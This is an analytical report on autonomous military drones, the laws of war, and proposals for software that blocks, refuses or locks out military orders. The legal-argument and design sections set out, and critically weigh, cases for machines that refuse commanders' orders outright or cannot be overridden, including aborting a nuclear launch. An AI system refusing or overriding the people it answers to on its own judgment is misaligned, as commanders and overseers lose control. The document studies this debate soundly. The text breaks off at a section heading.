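# Autonomous Military Drones and Whether AI Could Be Relied On to Stop or Restrain Military Operations

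## What military drones decide for themselves, and where software could stop an attack

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that carries no crew. For most of the history of armed drones, a remote operator controlled the drone, watched through its camera and decided when to fire. Software now does some of this work. In the war in Ukraine, some drones recognise a tank, follow it and steer into it after the pilot has lost contact, and a few choose their own targets.

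Software that can recognise a tank might also recognise an ambulance and hold fire. Some engineers, lawyers and campaigners have gone further and proposed software that would refuse an unlawful order, or advise a government against using force at all. "Automatic restraint" here means any software function that blocks, delays, aborts or refuses a military action, or advises against it. How far people could rely on it depends a good deal on where it runs, because a program on board a drone has different information and powers from one at headquarters.

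### One strike, step by step

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an unplanned strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call the sequence the kill chain.

In the find step, a surveillance camera might show a vehicle under some trees. To fix the vehicle, staff turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and exactly where it is. They then track it, and if they lose sight of it they may have to identify it again. Most of the existing safeguards are in the target step. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and property nearby, check the vehicle against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and a no-strike list, and ask for approval. This step can take longer than any other. In the engage step, they confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order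 to attack. Afterwards they assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

The steps overlap in practice. When an armed drone spots the target itself, finding and fixing happen almost together, and the attack may go ahead without a lengthy approval. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater, though Hussein survived. An hour is no longer especially fast, and the US Air Force expects some targets to leave only minutes for the whole process.

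Software does more of this work on some drones than on others. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts three to six people for a single first-person-view drone, the small type that a pilot flies remotely using its live video. The crew includes the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

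A drone that guides itself in the last stretch is a piloted drone with an added module. A speaker at a CSIS briefing, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, said the module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, recognises objects and locks on to one. The pilot flies to the area and picks the target, and the software steers the rest of the way. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported the same division of labour in June. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes one such package that covers the final 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reported lock-on at about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, and a rise in successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, so the figures may be too favourable.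 "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which could endanger people nearby.

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on such weapons, gave an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Engineers train an image classifier to recognize Russian tanks and put it on a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can circle while it searches. The munition flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs the classifier on one object after another until the classifier labels one a tank. The munition then attacks, and nobody can call it back.

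| Step | Remotely piloted | Self-guiding in the last stretch | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | People watching video | People, sometimes with recognition software | Software, within an area people chose |
| Fix (identify) | People | People, sometimes with recognition software | Software, by comparison with a stored profile |
| Track | People | Software, after lock-on | Software |
| Target (select and approve) | A commander approves this object | A commander approves this object, before lock-on | A commander approves a type of object; software selects the one to hit |
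| Engage | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Assess | People | People | People, if any pictures come back |

The approval row matters most for restraint. A commander using a piloted drone approves an immediate attack on a specific vehicle, while a commander using an autonomous weapon approves attacks on a kind of vehicle, within some area and for some length of time. The facts about any particular vehicle become available only later, when perhaps nobody is watching. People can still set limits before launch. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map a human had drawn. A drone with last-stretch guidance has a smaller version of the same problem, because its tracker has to keep a chosen object in view but doesn't have to detect that a child has walked up to the truck.

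### Jamming, speed and numbers

Jamming is the most immediate reason to hand more steps to software. According to CSIS, most drones crash or drift off course when they lose the radio link to their operator. Some Ukrainian units instead connect the drone to its operator with kilometres of optical fibre, but the fibre can snap. Software that lets the drone continue without a link is cheaper. A specialist who spoke to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described the usual compromise, in which the operator flies the drone close to the target and the drone then searches for it. He still wanted an operator involved, because a drone that flies 200 km on its own may develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

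Jamming can also block the order to abort, which travels over the same radio link as the order to attack. Once that link fails, no person can stop the drone, so any restraint has to be built into the drone already.

Speed matters most in defence. Since the early 1980s, about 40 armed forces have fielded weapons such as the Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun. Horowitz told Schneider that when more missiles approach than a crew can handle, an operator can switch the gun to an algorithm that finds and hits them. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the gun would fire too slowly to save the ship.

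A shortage of crews is another reason to automate. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands a month. Each strike takes three to six people, so a country short of soldiers runs out of crews before it runs out of drones. The shift to autonomy is still at an early stage. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. McAuliffe, writing in September 2026, found no reliable totals but thought the share was still small.

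### What counts as autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, once a person has activated them. The weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and it strikes when the reading matches a general "target profile". The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

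This definition doesn't require AI, so it includes landmines. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person chose, such as the drone with last-stretch guidance. It also excludes targeting software that finds, ranks or checks targets for people to approve. CSIS objects to the usual focus on the drone. It argues that the choice happens in the program that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs hundreds of drones, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that program. However autonomous weapons are defined, a restraint built into the drone does not restrain the program that sent it.

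Some attacks are hard to classify because operators and software each make part of the targeting decision. In July 2026, operators directed a Russian drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and its software then apparently selected the exact object to hit, according to an investigation that Outlook India summarises.

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's position relative to "the loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal classes, and they can mislead. A jammed drone can go from "in" to "out" in mid-flight. A person "on the loop" of a gun facing several missiles may have only a few seconds to halt it. A commander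 who approves whatever the screen proposes still counts as "in". Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", in which people keep enough understanding, time and power to decide on each use of force, though they disagree about what this requires.

Most autonomous weapons in service work under tight limits. They shoot at missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries that offensive drones are loosening those limits.

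### The rules that a stop would have to serve

Most proposals for automatic restraint are based on the standards of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles matter throughout.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Software has a fair chance of recognizing objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status rarely changes. Other objects become targets through use. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a lawful target while it does so, but afterwards it is a civilian vehicle again, even though it looks the same on camera.

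Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The harm and the advantage have no common unit, and both can change. For example, the value of destroying a radar depends on what the rest of the force is doing that day, which a drone's camera cannot show.

Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to comply with the other two duties. According to Queguiner in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, they rested on custom and a broad reading of older treaties until the diplomatic conference of 1974–77 wrote them into Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and give warning where they can. They must also call off or pause an attack once it becomes clear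 that the target is not a military objective or that the attack would do disproportionate harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs.

This duty to cancel is the closest thing in existing law to a mandate for automatic restraint, but it is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because someone must be monitoring an attack to notice that it is unlawful. The ICRC concludes that users must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use, and that this is possible only under strict limits. It accepts that technical features matter when a commander chooses between weapons, but holds that a self-deactivation mechanism or similar device does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. It wants a person to be able to monitor and deactivate the weapon, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where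 no person can. These are the views of an organisation campaigning for a treaty, and states remain divided over whether they need one.

The laws of war also forbid attacks on fighters who are surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. A drone may struggle to identify them by camera, because someone laying down a rifle can look much like someone about to shoulder one, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. Even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, states including Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk.

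### Four places for a brake

An automatic check in the weapon itself could stop an attack between target recognition and detonation. It works even when the link to the operator is down, and it uses the latest images of the scene. But it has to run on a cheap chip, with pictures from one camera and no information about the wider battle.

Targeting software could include a check at the step where staff already consult no-strike lists and estimate civilian harm. The check can use maps, records and several sensors at once, and it could block any target that fails. But it runs before the drone leaves, so it could miss an ambulance that arrives later.

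A general-purpose language model, the kind behind commercial chatbots, could refuse to help plan an attack. Such models mostly run in distant data centres, and Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that a model which works only through the cloud can hardly steer an autonomous weapon, since the weapon generally has no data link. He also judged in March 2026 that language models were not ready for that role. A refusal would therefore come earlier, during planning or analysis, when the model has only the user's description of the situation, which could be mistaken or deliberately false.

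The last place software could stop an attack is in advising leaders on whether to use force at all, before anyone has picked a target. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior officials trusting AI tools too much than about rogue drones, because the training and procedures that bind troops don't necessarily apply to the people at the top. A leader who trusts such a tool too much could follow its advice to strike as readily as its advice to wait.

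### What it would take to rely on it

Relying on automatic restraint means expecting it to act when it should, to stay inactive when it should not act, to keep working even against the wishes of the people it restrains, and to have an authority that those people accept.

A missed stop is a failure to halt an action that the restraint should have halted, while a false stop halts an action that was lawful and intended. False stops can also kill, since a ship's crew may die if its gun wrongly holds fire. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to weigh the dangers of a hasty strike against harm to friendly forces and the loss of the target.

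The two errors trade against each other, since a more cautious setting produces fewer missed stops and more false ones. Rarity makes the trade worse. Take invented numbers: of 1,000 planned strikes, 20 ought not to happen, and the software catches 90 percent of those while wrongly stopping 5 percent of the rest. It makes 18 correct stops, misses 2, and produces 49 false stops (5 percent of 980). Nearly three-quarters of all its stops are then mistakes, though neither error rate sounds terrible. Crews would notice. They would probably start to override it, meaning that they go ahead despite the stop, and some of the 18 good stops would disappear along with the 49 bad ones. ("Override" also covers the opposite case, in which a person halts a machine that is going ahead.)

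Error rates don't show whether a software restraint would stay in place under pressure. The armed force that wants the strike normally owns the software, and can expand the area where the drone may attack, lower the confidence required to attack, or remove the check. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers continually retrain their recognition models to keep up with Russian camouflage. An update that removes a restraint could be delivered the same way.

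Acceptance of software that restrains military force is harder to measure, and it depends on the setting. Hardly anyone would defend a drone attack on an ambulance, so law and public opinion support a check that prevents one. But when a program advises a president against a war, there is no agreed right answer and no obvious reason the president should obey it.

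## The legal and ethical arguments over a machine that can refuse an order

Soldiers must normally obey orders, but the law of war requires them to disobey a manifestly unlawful one, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot escape punishment by blaming the officer who gave it. Some legal scholars want to extend the duty to disobey to software. If they are right, automatic restraint would have a place in the chain of command rather than being only an optional safety feature.

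### What the law asks of a soldier

Grimal and Pollard, of the University of Buckingham in England, make one of the most detailed cases for machine refusal in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021). They start with how armed forces treat refusal by people.

An order is "manifestly" unlawful only if a person of ordinary understanding would recognise it at once as a crime, such as torture or a deliberate attack on civilians. The term doesn't cover orders whose illegality becomes clear only after legal analysis, because armies don't expect soldiers to conduct a legal review of every instruction. British law allows up to ten years in prison for disobeying a lawful command, so a soldier who refuses an order risks prison if a court later finds that the order was lawful.

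The United States stays close to this minimum. Its soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and they can plead superior orders unless they knew the order was unlawful or anyone of ordinary sense would have known it was. German doctrine goes further. A German soldier should not carry out an order that violates human dignity, that is of no use to military service, or that nobody could reasonably expect the soldier to carry out in the situation. Grimal and Pollard trace this doctrine to the Nazi period, when soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally.

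The United States and Germany responded very differently to officers who refused to support the Iraq war. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he thought the war illegal. American military courts treat the decision to wage war as a political question, so he could not present that defence, and he left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major had earlier refused to work on a NATO computing project that might have supported the war. Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005, citing his freedom of conscience and ruling that the law required "thinking" obedience. It allowed him to take on other work.

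Both men objected to a war rather than a particular attack, so neither case is a good guide to what would happen to a pilot who refused to bomb a house. But anyone writing a duty to disobey into software would have to choose between the American and German versions, or invent another.

### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard propose another standard for refusing orders. They think the American standard is too lax for a machine because it would block only obviously criminal orders, and that the German one is too vague because human dignity has no agreed definition that a programmer could turn into code. Their "robot rules of engagement" combine the law of war with the country's own rules of engagement, which are often stricter.

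An order would pass through a chain of separate programs. The first authenticates it by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it. Three more then run continuously and in parallel, one each for distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the order passes, another program compares it with other treaties, the customs of war and the country's military manuals, and checks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If the order passes every check, it goes ahead.

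If an order fails anywhere in the chain, the machine can respond in one of three ways. It can report the problem to whoever gave the order, who may then issue a similar one ("passive refusal"). It can reject the order immediately but still accept a similar one later ("active refusal"). Or it can reject the order and block others like it ("preventative refusal").

A soldier may hesitate to refuse an order for fear of a court-martial or of looking like a coward. Software has no such fear, because it has no career, family or comrades, and it can search thousands of pages of rules faster than any officer. Grimal and Pollard's case for a machine that can refuse orders requires only that it catch some human mistakes. This is a narrower claim than that of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could behave better than soldiers on the battlefield.

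Even so, their proportionality check requires the machine to put numbers on lives and on military advantage, which have no common unit. They accept that this is controversial, and reply that a machine could not assess proportionality at all without such numbers. That's true, but it's as much a reason to doubt the check as to expect the numbers. They also argue that once such machines are available, the duty to take feasible precautions will oblige commanders to use them and to respect their refusals. But a duty to consult a source of information doesn't imply a duty to obey it. A commander who must consult a map, for example, can still disregard it after learning that a bridge it shows has collapsed.

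The machine's independence from its own government is also doubtful. Grimal and Pollard conclude that a robot ordered to obtain information "by any means necessary" must refuse to torture, even if a national manual permits harsh methods, because military manuals may add to international law but not subtract from it. The United States permitted such methods under George W. Bush by narrowing its definition of torture. Yet Grimal and Pollard also expect any state that adopts the rules to adapt them to its own practice. A government willing to redefine torture for its interrogators could presumably have its robots programmed with the same definition.

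Their favourite analogy is the anti-stall system in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far for the wings to keep producing enough lift. It overrides a human error, and almost everybody is glad of it. In a footnote they acknowledge the obvious counter-example, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its system acted on false sensor readings and pushed the nose down in normal flight. Two crews could not recover, and the whole fleet was grounded in 2019. The example deserves more than a footnote, because it shows what happens when an automatic correction is wrong and the people on board can't overrule it in time. A stall is also much easier to detect than an unlawful attack, because it depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air, which an instrument can measure, whereas no instrument measures whether civilian harm is excessive.

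The analogy works better where the missing fact is already in electronic form. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their checks might have detected the identification signal the airliner was transmitting. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the launch, but computers are at least good at matching signals.

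#### A nuclear launch, worked through

In the most extreme scenario, two nuclear powers are already at war. The president of one authorises a nuclear attack. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail.

On the submarine, authentication is fairly easy, because the program only has to check whether the president's personal codes match. The target may also pass if it is a military installation. Proportionality is harder, because a program on a submarine cannot estimate the consequences of a nuclear strike for a whole region. Grimal and Pollard suggest that it might accept the order if someone at the strategic level had authorised the expected civilian harm, but this would leave the most important judgment to the people the machine is supposed to check.

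The precautions check could do more to restrain a launch. If the program calculated that some other weapon would achieve a similar result, it should hold the launch at least until it had more information about the order. If it had found, before the link failed, that the country had tried every other appropriate means, it should let the launch proceed. The program might also detect signs that someone had overwritten the order or issued it maliciously, in which case it could refuse.

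Grimal and Pollard choose passive over preventative refusal here, despite the stakes, because they think people will keep making the strategic decisions and doubt that states would accept anything stronger. The machine would give the commander something like a "gut feeling" that the order was wrong. But in their conclusion they say such a machine should abort a nuclear launch if any check raises a red flag. That is a much stronger response, because a commander determined to fire could ignore a warning. Passive refusal also means going back to the person who gave the order, and in this scenario the link to the president is dead. Neither response on the submarine would stop the general from launching elsewhere, which is one reason Grimal and Pollard want checks as high up the chain of command as possible.

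### Whether a blocked person has obeyed the law

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on military technology, sees a problem with a machine that can refuse orders even if it works and the commander cannot bypass it. He observes in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026) that almost everyone treats machine refusal as harmless or beneficial. Amnesty International, for example, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon that could refuse would be less objectionable.

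He objects that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. To comply, a commander must know the rule, be able to break it, and intentionally choose not to. If software would have blocked the unlawful strike anyway, the commander's choice makes no difference. He calls the result "some third thing", neither compliance nor violation. The problem grows as software follows the law more closely, because the user has less to decide.

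Holland Michel is right that an officer who orders a strike on a crowded market hasn't respected the law just because the drone's software blocks it. The officer may have attempted a war crime, and an armed force that counted the episode as a success and moved on would be making a serious mistake. But the people in the market would still be alive. Holland Michel concedes that the practical consequences might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance, and for civilians those consequences are most of what the law is for. Armies also keep weapons in locked armouries, and few people worry that this deprives soldiers of the chance to obey the law.

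One version of the argument would show that a machine's ability to refuse orders does harm. He warns that as users lose the capacity to comply, they will find it harder to meet the standards for lawful use of autonomous weapons. Commanders who expect the software to catch unlawful strikes might stop looking for them. Each unlawful strike the software missed would then be more dangerous, because nobody else was checking. This prediction needs evidence about how people act when a machine checks their work. Without it, the argument establishes that refusal cannot replace human judgment, but not that it makes matters worse.

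### The freedom to hold fire

A machine could follow the law and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

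Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base a case against autonomous weapons on the story, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such weapons could obey the law of war better than people do. They argue that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to. Human soldiers use that freedom unpredictably, out of compassion or principle, or for reasons they can't explain, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force to the full extent its instructions allow.

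Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on the ability to do otherwise, whatever the motive. The more common argument, that machines lack compassion, has a well-known weakness: soldiers also feel anger and fear, and civilians die as a result. Shany and Shereshevsky don't need to show that human emotions do more good than harm overall, but someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will still want to know whether they do, and Walzer's stories are too few to answer that question.

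A designer might try to write mercy into the rules, for example by forbidding attacks on soldiers who are bathing. Rules of engagement already forbid some attacks that the law allows. But such a rule would be one more fixed instruction, and Orwell had no instruction to spare the soldier who was holding up his trousers.

The argument is much stronger against weapons that fire by themselves than against software that only stops attacks. If Orwell's rifle had locked whenever he aimed at a civilian, he could still have spared the half-dressed man, because the lock would only have prevented him from shooting when the software objected. Automatic restraint therefore leaves room for mercy when it is added to a human decision, but not when it is used as an excuse to remove the human on the grounds that the software will prevent anything illegal.

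### If machines do not decide, who is refusing?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, rejects all objections that rest on machines not being human. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that people who say a machine must not "decide" to kill are treating it as a kind of person. An autonomous weapon executes targeting rules that people gave it before activation, so when it kills, the people who chose the rules have decided to kill.

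Heller also thinks the critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired, biased and frightened, and psychologists have found these faults hard to train away. He expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than soldiers ever have, and he objects to any principle that would forbid them even if they reduced civilian deaths. He argues that the law doesn't require compassion and that, in combat, the harm from stress and anger outweighs its benefits. He takes seriously the worry that armies that lose fewer soldiers may go to war more readily, but he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

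Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, reply that their argument never depended on soldiers being good. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic 2025) raises the concern that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment, whether or not it "decides" anything. Choosing a set of target characteristics is different from choosing, days later, to kill a particular person, especially when, as Heller accepts, nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will engage. Heller cites older weapons with a similar gap, such as the CAPTOR naval mine. Schwarz and Renic answer that weapons using AI to identify a wider range of targets leave much more uncertainty about what will be attacked.

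They also apply Heller's demand for realism to his own argument. If the comparison should use real soldiers, it should also use real machines, which engineers often train on limited or unsuitable data and which armed forces buy for speed. As evidence they cite targeting software of the type developed under Project Maven, a US military programme, with which a person may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The figure is damning, but it describes people approving a machine's suggestions, so it is at least as much a reason for concern about human control as about autonomy. Their doubts about the software are a judgment of the technology they saw in 2025, and Heller's optimism is a forecast, so neither can replace a test.

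Heller's point that a weapon doesn't decide to kill also applies to refusing an order. When software blocks a commander's order, it applies a rule that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps a general, a ministry lawyer or a company engineer. "Robot disobedience" is therefore a disagreement between the commander and whoever wrote the rule, and someone has to choose whose instruction takes priority.

### Who gets the last word

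A machine can reliably restrain military operations only if people sometimes cannot overrule it, which limits human control. Designers who want both must specify who can overrule the machine and when.

One way to reduce the conflict is to count limits set beforehand as a form of control. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view for weapons that nobody can recall after launch. He compares their user to someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning and cannot touch it again. That person still controls the temperature, and is to blame if a sick visitor finds the room too cold. Wood calls a weapon with well-chosen limits on its targets and area of use "will-extending", since it carries out what its user intended. By the same reasoning, a commander who forbids a drone to strike hospitals, and arranges that nobody can lift the ban during battle, is exercising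 control in advance. However, Wood assumes that users are trying in good faith to follow the law. Restraint is most needed when they aren't, and someone else would then have to set the limits.

There are roughly three ways to divide authority between software and the people in the field. The software can give advice only. It can stop an attack but let people override the stop, with their names and reasons recorded. Or it can impose a locked stop, which nobody in the field can override, though someone at headquarters might be able to. These options correspond loosely to the three kinds of refusal that Grimal and Pollard describe.

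| | Advice only | Stop with recorded override | Locked stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software objects to a lawful attack | The commander can ignore it | The commander loses time and must give reasons | The attack fails, whatever the commander knows |
| The software objects to an unlawful attack that the commander wants | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead and leaves evidence | The attack fails |
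| Nearest type in Grimal and Pollard | Passive refusal | Active refusal | Preventative refusal |

The invented figures from the previous section (18 correct stops, 2 missed and 49 false) illustrate the tradeoff. A locked stop, which crews cannot override, lets 2 unlawful strikes go ahead and blocks 49 lawful ones. If crews could override it, and reversed about 90 percent of the false stops but also half of the correct ones, it would block about 5 lawful strikes and 11 unlawful ones would go ahead. The lock therefore prevents 9 more unlawful strikes but blocks 44 more lawful ones, or about five for each unlawful strike prevented.

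Whether that is acceptable depends on what the five were. Little is lost if they were attacks on parked supply trucks that a drone could find again tomorrow, but the loss is intolerable if they were shots at missiles approaching a ship. This favours locked stops for a short list of things that are almost never lawful targets and that software can recognise, and advice or recorded override for everything that depends on context, including most questions of proportionality. Recorded override also answers part of Holland Michel's complaint, because any decision to break the law is still the commander's. But its effect depends on somebody reading the records and acting on them. In a unit whose superiors want the strikes, commanders may get used to typing in a reason and going ahead.

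If only headquarters can lift a locked stop through a remote override, nobody can lift it when jamming cuts the radio link.

Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), offers a way to choose among these arrangements. According to PRIO's (2025) summary of her argument, most policies call for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" without explaining what purpose the human serves. She distinguishes the purpose of human involvement, its type, and its target (what the policy is meant to govern), so that designers can fit the person's position, information and oversight to a particular goal.

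The purposes raised in the debates above favour different designs. If people are there to catch the machine's mistakes, they need the power to override a false stop, and enough time and information to recognise one. Keeping somebody responsible requires a named person and a record, and a recorded override provides both. Preserving the freedom to show mercy requires only that a person can always decline to fire, so it is compatible with a locked stop. If the software is meant to prevent crimes by the people in the field, giving them an override largely defeats its purpose. A policy of "human control" that doesn't specify which of these purposes it serves could be used to justify any of the three arrangements.

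Outsiders may claim authority too, as when a supplier sets limits that its military customer doesn't want. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to let its language models power fully autonomous weapons. According to *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026), the refusal escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

Legal and moral argument can establish that a blocked order still needs investigating, that a software lock on attacks against hospitals doesn't reduce a soldier's freedom to show mercy, and that the people the lock is meant to restrain shouldn't have the power to lift it. It cannot establish that the software works. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that following the laws of war is much harder for a machine than it looks, because rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning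 across everything the agent knows. Designs and tests will have to show whether engineers can overcome those difficulties, even for one rule and one kind of target.

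## Designs for weapons that hold their fire

Between 2006 and 2009, Ronald Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an "ethical governor", a program that checks each lethal action against coded legal rules before a robot may carry it out. It remains one of the most detailed designs for automatic restraint on board a weapon. The U.S. Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that the project was "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Pentagon.

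The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the software that controls the robot and the hardware that moves or fires. If the control software proposes a lethal action that would break a rule, the governor replaces it with a permissible action or with none. It also reports the rule to the operator and the robot's planning software so that they can make another plan.

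### How the governor decides

The governor uses prohibitions, which forbid an attack, and obligations, which require one. Obligations come only from the mission's rules of engagement, but prohibitions can also come from the law of war. Each rule is a short record that gives its type, its origin, a description for human readers, a logical formula, and whether the rule is active.

Before every shot, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then runs four checks in order:

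1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? The perception software gives each object a class and a certainty score, and people set the minimum score before the mission. Below it, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look but may not fire.
2. Does the attack break any prohibition? A single one is enough to block it.
3. Does at least one obligation require the attack? If none does, the robot holds fire.
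4. Can some combination of weapon and release point keep the expected civilian harm within the permitted level?

The robot fires only if it has sufficiently identified the target, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the civilian harm is acceptable.

The third check makes holding fire the default, because the law permits many attacks that nobody has ordered. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that any lethal action by a robot must be obligatory and not merely permissible. But this also means that if all four checks favour an attack, the robot must attack and cannot show mercy as Orwell did.

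The fourth check searches for an acceptable weapon and release point. People first rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries one release point after another. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that combines casualties and damage to buildings. If even that is too much for the target's rating, the software tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the robot holds fire.

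Arkin's team called these values hypothetical, and a real force would choose its own. Harm and military advantage have no common unit, so the governor relies on people to decide beforehand how much harm a given advantage justifies. Whoever rates a target 5 has therefore settled most of the proportionality question before the drone takes off.

### A convoy beside a hospital

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one demonstration, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs patrols a fixed route. It may attack small convoys, tanks and groups of soldiers, but only inside two marked zones, where the targets have a necessity rating of 2. The drone finds an enemy convoy in the second zone, close to a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software, which the team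 had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes a strike.

| Check | What the simulator supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Pass |
| Prohibitions | The convoy is inside a permitted zone, and no rule forbids attacking it | Pass |
| Obligations | The mission's rules require attacks on enemy convoys | Attack required |
| Civilian harm | The positions of the hospital, apartments and taxi, the blast radius of each weapon, and the rating of 2 | Some release points fail because the bomb would damage the hospital; at least one passes |

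The governor approves a GBU-12 from a release point that spares both buildings, though the blast may kill the people in the taxi.

A Hellfire missile would probably have spared the taxi as well. The team's invented figures gave the missile a 20-foot danger radius for civilians and a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, against 2,000 feet and 90 percent for the bomb. The team's search stops at the first weapon that passes, so the governor minimised the harm from the bomb without checking whether the missile would do less. A human commander might well have chosen the bomb too, but would have had to do so knowingly.

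A second demonstration shows how a rule can change when someone turns it into code. The drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, which the software classes as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. As written, the rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but its formula forbids attacks on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. The broader version protects mourners and gravestones, but it would also protect an enemy column parked beside a museum.

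The simulations show that programmers can write legal rules as logic and that the resulting program blocks what the rules forbid, but they assume that the inputs are true. The simulator supplied the governor with the hospital's location and the information that the vehicles were hostile, whereas a real drone would have to work these out from its sensors and from maps that may be old. If its perception software confidently labelled an ambulance as an enemy truck, the attack could pass all four checks. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" at the time, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually.

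More elaborate rules also leave more room for error, because they depend on more facts. If an attack depends on five facts, and the software gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only about 77 percent of the time. Not every wrong fact leads to a wrong decision, however.

### Overruling the governor

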